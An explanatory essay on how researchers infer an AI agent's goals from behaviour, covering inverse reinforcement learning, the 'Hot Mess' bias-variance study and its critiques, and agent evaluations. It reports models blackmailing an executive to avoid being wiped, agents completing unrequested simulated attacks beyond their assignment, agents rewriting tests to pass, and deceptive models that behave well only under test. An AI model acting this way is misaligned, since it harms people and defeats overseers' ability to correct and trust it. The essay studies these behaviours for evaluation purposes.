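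Even a small error can matter. Give every situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ never changes the policy, because it changes the total reward of every route from the same starting point by the same amount. This is the same freedom as the free choice of v above. But if the observer assumes a discount factor of γ₁ and the true one is γ₂, the added reward is

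γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets has no effect on an agent with discount factor γ₂, but the last part does. If γ₁ = 0.99, γ₂ = 0.98 and the potential in the corner is 1,000, the last part gives the agent 10 extra points every time it arrives there. The observer can't rule this reward out from the data.

Skalse and Abate left open whether a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that there is no such guarantee for a very wide class of models. This is a worst-case result, and an observer can avoid much of the problem by considering only simple rewards. For example, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best if only one transition earns a reward, though it can when there are two objects in the maze.

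Skalse and Abate also show that behaviour in one environment can't guarantee correct predictions after the environment changes, even if the observer's model of the noise is exactly right. Changing only the starting square doesn't cause this problem, but opening a gap in a wall does. The gap allows a move that was impossible before, and the policy's earlier runs are consistent with any reward for that move.

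### What mistakes reveal

Noise can also help an observer who understands it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove this in *Human irrationality* with a choice between two actions. One is worth a positive whole number θ, and the other is worth nothing. A perfect agent always takes the first action, whatever θ is, so its behaviour gives no information about θ. A Boltzmann-rational agent at temperature T takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ/T)). At T = 1, this is 73% for θ = 1, 88% for θ = 2 and 95% for θ = 3, so an observer who knows the temperature can work out θ from the probability.

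With three objects, noise also shows how the agent ranks the ones it usually passes up. Suppose a gem is worth 2, a line 1 and a key 0:

| Object | Value | Perfect choice | Boltzmann choice, T = 1 | Boltzmann choice if the line and key swap values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gem | 2 | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Line | 1 | 0% | 24% | 9% |
| Key | 0 | 0% | 9% | 24% |

The perfect agent always takes the gem, so its runs can't show whether it prefers the line or the key. The noisy agent takes the line more often than the key, and the natural logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, 24.5/9.0, gives the difference in value, 1. After 100 runs, there is less than a 1% chance that it will have taken the key at least as often as the line. An experimenter can learn the perfect agent's second choice by removing the gem and running the agent again, but noise makes this extra experiment unnecessary.

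How much an observer can learn from the agent's choices depends on the amount of noise. If the gem were worth 10 more than either alternative, the noisy agent would take something else only about once in 11,000 runs, so an observer would rarely see the choices that reveal its ranking. With too much noise, all three shares approach one third.

Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of imperfect choice, including Boltzmann noise, short-sightedness and excessive optimism, in 20 small random environments, using simulated agents whose rewards they knew. For every kind except uneven weighting of gains and losses, at least one setting let the observer infer the reward more accurately than perfect choice did, provided the observer knew exactly how the agent deviated. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, identifying the reward with certainty would have required 1.39 units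 of information. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.70 units, while those who planned seven steps ahead revealed 0.004 because they behaved much the same under all four rewards.

An observer who wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the initial guess. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that the Boltzmann rule is fairly robust, because a short-sighted agent falls outside the range of errors that the rule tolerates. Such an agent often takes an action that is bad for its long-run reward, and takes it consistently. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, the agent heads for a small nearby reward because its planning doesn't extend to a larger one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more. An observer who knew the agent was short-sighted but misjudged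 how short-sighted usually did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise, so an approximate model is often enough to avoid this mistake.

### What access to the network adds

Reading a network's action probabilities directly removes the error from a limited number of runs, but none of the ambiguity described above. Armstrong and Mindermann, like Cao and colleagues, already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Exact probabilities are still useful for comparing behaviour across environments, where a small shift in the probability of a choice may be the only evidence of the policy's goal.

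Editing the network can reveal more, because explanations that predict the same ordinary behaviour may predict different behaviour after an edit. Suppose a policy reaches a gem in 80% of mazes and a line in the rest. It may detect both objects and prefer the gem. Or it may value them equally but detect the line in only 40% of mazes. It would then go to the gem in the other 60% and in half of the mazes where it detects both, which also gives 60% + 20% = 80%. Restoring the missing signal for the line would barely change the share of mazes in which the policy reaches the gem in the first case, but would reduce it to 50% in the second. The restored signal has to be about as strong as the network's normal one.

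Mini and colleagues' edits to the maze network are evidence of this kind. Changing the activations that track the cheese often sent the mouse to a different square, which we would have no reason to expect if the policy were following a fixed list of moves. But the edits don't rule out the reversed explanation, in which the policy dislikes cheese and plans against its own interests, because that explanation predicts the same change of direction.

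Researchers can also try to read an agent's beliefs from its network. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains that beliefs, goals and behaviour constrain one another, but that researchers often know only the behaviour. Arghal and colleagues therefore extract a language model's map of the grid and its plan from its internal activations. They can then judge its moves against these as well as against the real grid. If the model moves away from the goal because its map is wrong, the move is not evidence that it is aiming at something else.

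Rajcic and Søgaard object that looking for goals inside a network requires assumptions too. Researchers have to decide in advance which goals to look for and assume that a goal corresponds to some distinct state of the network. A network could reliably pursue the cheese without having such a state.

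## Whether variation between runs means there is no stable goal

Looking for a goal inside a network assumes that it has one. Language models give some reason for doubt, because the same model with the same instructions may do its job in one run and something quite different in the next. A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that acts on what it writes, for example by running commands or sending emails. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, and the software usually samples their text one word fragment, or token, at a time.

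When people call such an agent erratic, they may mean any of four things. Suppose its job is to repair a program that fails an automatic test:

- Its outcomes vary if the program passes the test after some runs and not after others.
- Its plans vary if it sometimes repairs the fault and sometimes rewrites the test, in both cases to get a pass.
- Its goals vary if it works towards a sound program in some runs and only towards a pass in others.
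- It has no goal if no outcome predicts its actions much better than a uniform guess does, so that its maximum entropy goal-directedness is close to zero for every goal we try.

An agent with one plan and one goal can still have varying outcomes, simply because it makes mistakes.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They ran each model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts. For a numerical outcome x with target y and average m, the split is

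average of (x − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (x − m)².

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the average outcome is from the target. The second is the variance, which measures how widely individual runs spread around their average. The formula is exact because the only other term, 2(m − y) times the average of x − m, is zero. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the total variance over a set of tasks divided by the total error.

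Take two robots that should stop at square 0 on a line. They have the same error, but it has the opposite make-up.

| Robot | Where it stops | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | Always at +3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Scattered | At +3 or −3, equally often | 9 | 0 | 9 | 100% |

If a model fails a right-or-wrong task in a share w of runs, its error is w, its squared bias is w² and its variance is w(1 − w), so its error-incoherence is 1 − w. Rare failures therefore count as highly incoherent even when they are purposeful. For example, a failure that occurs in 10% of runs is 90% incoherent.

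### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025 but are well behind today's models. They also trained small networks.

| Task | What the model does | What they compared between runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | The probability it gives to each answer |
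| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs faults in real software | Which automatic tests the repaired program passes |
| Model-written evaluations | Answers questions about matters such as being shut down or retrained | The option it chooses, or the meaning of a free answer |
| Synthetic optimiser | Moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function | Where it ends up |

Each language model answered each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, these answers came from ten prompts with different worked examples, with three answers to each prompt. Their variance therefore combines sampling noise with the model's consistent responses to different examples, just as variance across many mazes, with one run in each, combines noise with the effects of layout. The software repairs and model-written evaluations repeated the same prompt, so their variance doesn't include this effect.

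Their clearest finding is that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model and task when they sorted questions by how much reasoning a model wrote on average. Harder questions take more reasoning, so to control for difficulty, they also split each model's answers to the same question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was about the same. Error-incoherence was also higher when agents took more actions than usual on the same software repair.

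An unusually long answer is a sign of scattered errors, but giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. These results therefore don't show that more reasoning causes scattered errors.

Averaging several answers helped more. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. If a model's error is half bias and half variance, averaging eight answers cuts its error-incoherence from 50% to 11%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with 320 answers per question from o4-mini. They point out that averaging is often impractical for agents, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged after they are taken.

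The findings on model size are mixed. Among Qwen3 models, larger ones had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and somewhat higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though the second trend is noisy. Gemma3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama3 models did not. In the accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent" and the finding on length their most robust.

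The synthetic optimiser showed a clearer effect of size. As the networks grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell faster than variance, which Hägele and colleagues take to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. But these networks always wrote their most probable digit, so each starting point led to only one result. All of the variance came from differences among 4,096 starting points, not from sampling, so the experiment doesn't measure whether a network behaves differently when it faces the same situation twice.

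They also include an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent. The survey adds little evidence because it had so few participants and didn't measure behaviour.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They make an exception for goals that developers train by mistake. If the training reward is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, which makes it more important to get rewards right.

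### Scattered answers and scattered goals

The two robots show why it is risky to infer varying goals from varying outcomes. Suppose there are charging points at +3 and −3, and the scattered robot always drives to one or the other. Its goal of reaching a charging point is the same in every run, yet its error is all variance. If a jammed wheel always stops the steady robot at +3, that robot may have no goal at all.

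RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) makes a similar objection. A model with a variance of one-thousandth and a bias of one-millionth would count as almost entirely "incoherent", but it might still be able to pursue a harmful goal coherently. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that a consistent error can come from a lack of ability. The smallest networks in the synthetic experiment ended up in the wrong place because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming somewhere else.

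The measure can also rate a model with no aim as less incoherent than one that is usually right. In a version based on squared differences, with a single answer per run, a model that guesses at random among four options has an error-incoherence of 50%, while a model that makes one particular mistake in 10% of runs and is otherwise right scores 90%. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different version, based on the probabilities that models gave to each answer, but report similar results for both.

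One of the authors replied to RobertM that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", and the authors also revised the blog post. In a longer reply, an author argued that low bias is still good news, because if a model sometimes pursues a goal it wasn't trained for, at least it won't be the same goal in every copy of the model.

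They also disagreed about deceptive models, which behave well under test while waiting to pursue another aim. In a post, RobertM objected that the paper rules out such models by assumption. The author replied that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it consistently achieves an outcome that nobody wanted. In a separate exchange with a reader, RobertM wrote that deceptive models look friendly while someone is measuring them. This is true of the paper's tests, because a model that acts on its aim only when nobody is testing it adds nothing to the measured bias. The CoinRun policy similarly looked like a coin-seeker until Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

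A reader in the same discussion gave the best defence of the measure, arguing that a very capable agent with the wrong goal should usually know the best action for that goal and take it every time. Its failures should therefore be consistent, so scattered failures are evidence against such an agent. Another participant objected that the best strategy is sometimes random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player with the fixed goal of not being exploited chooses each option at random a third of the time, which makes their choices vary as much as possible. This objection matters for agents that face opponents or search for something new, but hardly for multiple-choice science questions, where the same answer is correct every time.

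The arithmetic doesn't guarantee the finding on length, though a commenter called it trivially obvious, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes and that there's no reason for consistent misbehaviour to grow with them. For a task with a right-or-wrong outcome, error-incoherence is 1 − w, so it falls as failures become more common. It was an open question whether models would fail hard tasks in the same way each time.

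*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation, unrelated to the models, for why long answers disagree with each other more often. A short argument can plausibly support only a few of the answers to a question, while a long one can support more, so this would happen whoever wrote the answers. The comparison within each question doesn't rule this out, because the range of answers an argument could support still varies with its length.

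The results are good evidence that outcomes vary more in long runs, but much weaker evidence about goals. An incorrect answer to a physics question doesn't show what a model is aiming at, and in the shutdown evaluations models only describe what they would do, without taking any actions. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected in almost every sample. Hägele and colleagues chose this example as one of the most variable in the dataset. It shows that the model's statements about shutdown were unstable, which doesn't necessarily mean its conduct would be.

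### Reasons stated in a single run

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not reveal their motives, because it is one sample from a huge number of possible texts. If a model writes that it must survive and then blackmails someone, survival may not be its goal, since it might have blackmailed the person just as often without that sentence.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this with a fictional scenario in which a model works as an email assistant. It learns from the company's emails that the company will wipe it that afternoon and that the executive in charge is hiding an affair. They collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four models. Then, for each sentence,

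1. they cut the reasoning off just before the sentence,
2. they let the model continue from there 100 times,
3. they picked out the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning, and
4. they compared how often each kind of outcome followed, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, with how often it followed when the original sentence stayed in.

This first comparison can underestimate a sentence's influence, because a model often comes back to the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the reasoning. The idea's resilience is the number of attempts this takes.

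Statements about self-preservation were the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four attempts to remove them. Their complete removal changed the distribution of outcomes by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If half the continuations ended in blackmail, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, had more effect.

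Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements are mostly rationalisations. They also call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether the models act to preserve themselves. One reason for caution is that removing a self-preservation statement leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt, so the threat could still influence the model whether or not the model mentions it. Testing for that would require removing the threat from the emails.

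Another of their experiments shows that something can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint's effect usually couldn't be traced to a single sentence.

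Editing the reasoning by hand is a less reliable test. When Macar and colleagues inserted their own sentences of doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail changed little. The effects were larger when they resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with that meaning, and in some cases blackmail stopped altogether. As with the edits to the maze network, changes that a model could have produced itself are better evidence of how it normally works.

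### Conduct as a rate

Evaluators of AI agents now often report how many runs contain a given behavior. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described tests in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks in 122 runs. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in these runs while looking for a way to complete its task. The institute had switched on internet access without explicitly telling the agents how they could use it, and it names this as a possible cause.

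The institute published a second set of figures in September. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attacks were simulated, and the institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

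OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes an OpenAI result in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both rankings can be correct, because a model's rate depends on the instructions, tools and obstacles in each test. Neither ranking shows that one model is more inclined to exceed its authority in general.

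The usual error bars apply to these rates, but even an exact rate of 29.2% would be compatible with very different agents:

- The agent may decide more or less at random, with the same 29.2% chance in every run.
- It may always complete such an attack in certain versions of the task and never in others.
- It may have a fixed policy of trying permitted routes first and leaving its assignment only when they fail, which happens in 29.2% of runs.

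In the last case the outcome varies, but the goal and even the plan are the same every time. The August tests provide some support for this kind of explanation. According to SecurityBrief UK, the institute believes the agent behaved as it did because it persistently pursued the objective it had been given. If so, the agent had the goal its evaluators intended but lacked a limit on how to pursue it.

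The rate of completed attacks also depends on both willingness and ability. If two agents each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and one always succeeded while the other succeeded one time in five, their rates would be 30% and 6%. A gap like the one between Astra and Sol could therefore arise between two equally willing agents. Evaluators would need to count attempts separately from successes to tell whether the agents differed in willingness.

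The error-incoherence measure doesn't help here because its upper limit depends on how often a policy errs. If the target is staying within the assignment, Astra's departures are at most 71% incoherent and Sol's at most 94%, and Sol's limit is higher only because its departures are rarer.

### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero makes a language model always write its most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and it is the language-model version of deterministic evaluation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that commercial language models still give varying answers at this setting, so an evaluator cannot rely on it to avoid measuring rates. tianpan.co's *Temperature zero is not determinism* (2026) recounts that the laboratory sent 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters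 at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, which first diverged at around the 103rd token.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. If two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one ranks higher, and all the later text then follows a different word.

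The order of addition changes between identical requests because a server processes requests from many users together in batches, according to the laboratory's explanation quoted in Willison (2025). Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Because of this and rounding, the answer to one person's question can depend on how many other people are using the service.

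Engineers can fix this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a program that runs language models. This version makes the model about 34% slower on average, compared with 61.5% for the laboratory's original version. It also lets the user fix the random seed of each request, so an evaluator can reproduce any particular run while still sampling at temperatures above zero.

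The 80 answers show where the model was close to a tie. How often each one appears depends on server traffic, so they are not a sample from the model's probabilities. Variation at temperature zero is therefore even weaker evidence of an unstable goal than variation between ordinary samples.

Even if greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable, it would still have the faults of deterministic evaluation. For example, it would give a rate of zero for an agent that oversteps its assignment with probability 0.29 at a single choice. When the agent reasons at length before choosing, the greedy text is one of a vast number of possible texts. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a greedy text of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so there's no reason to expect it to reach the agent's most common conclusion.

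Neither method consistently gets higher test scores. On mathematics problems, raising the temperature often improved models trained by reinforcement learning and made others worse. The scores count correct answers, so an agent's behaviour can change without changing its score.

### Testing whether the goal itself varies

An evaluator can test whether an agent's goal changes from run to run by giving it several choices within each run. Suppose it faces ten choices between a sound repair and a quick pass, and takes the sound repair 70% of the time overall. If it picks one goal at the start of each run and keeps it, all ten choices agree in every run. If it chooses independently each time, all ten agree in only about 3% of runs (0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰). The overall rate is 70% in both cases, so an evaluator who recorded only that rate would miss the difference.

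Agreement within a run could also come from the agent's own text, since an agent that has written down a plan tends to follow it. An experimenter can check this by stopping the run halfway, deleting the reasoning but keeping the files, and resuming the agent many times from that point. If it usually continues towards the same outcome, the text wasn't what kept it working towards that outcome, though the half-finished work might have been. Starting again from the original files would test that.

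Blocking an agent's plan shows the difference between the plan and the goal. Suppose the experimenter makes the automatic test impossible to edit. An agent that was rewriting the test to get a pass should look for another way to pass, perhaps by writing code that handles only the cases in the test. An agent that was aiming for a sound program should repair the fault. If an agent's plans differ between runs, but it responds to each block by finding another route to the same outcome, its goal is stable even though its plans vary.

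An agent may also lose track of its instructions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a test in which the experimenter repeats the relevant instruction just before the agent decides. If this corrects the behaviour, the agent had probably forgotten the instruction. A second test gives the agent an explicit way to ask for more information, which would correct failures that occur because it never checked. Only failures that persist after both changes would suggest that the agent's values are wrong. The post predicts that few would remain, but it reports no results.

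These tests need to use the same task each time. The maze network's choice between cheese and corner depends partly on the layout, and a language-model agent may likewise respond in a consistent way to prompt details that its evaluators consider irrelevant.

The claim that an agent has no goal at all needs much stronger evidence than failures that differ from run to run. Hägele and colleagues measure the share of a model's error that is variance, which can be close to 100% even if the model almost never fails. If an agent completes 95% of its tasks, the intended outcome predicts most of what it does, even if its failures have little in common.
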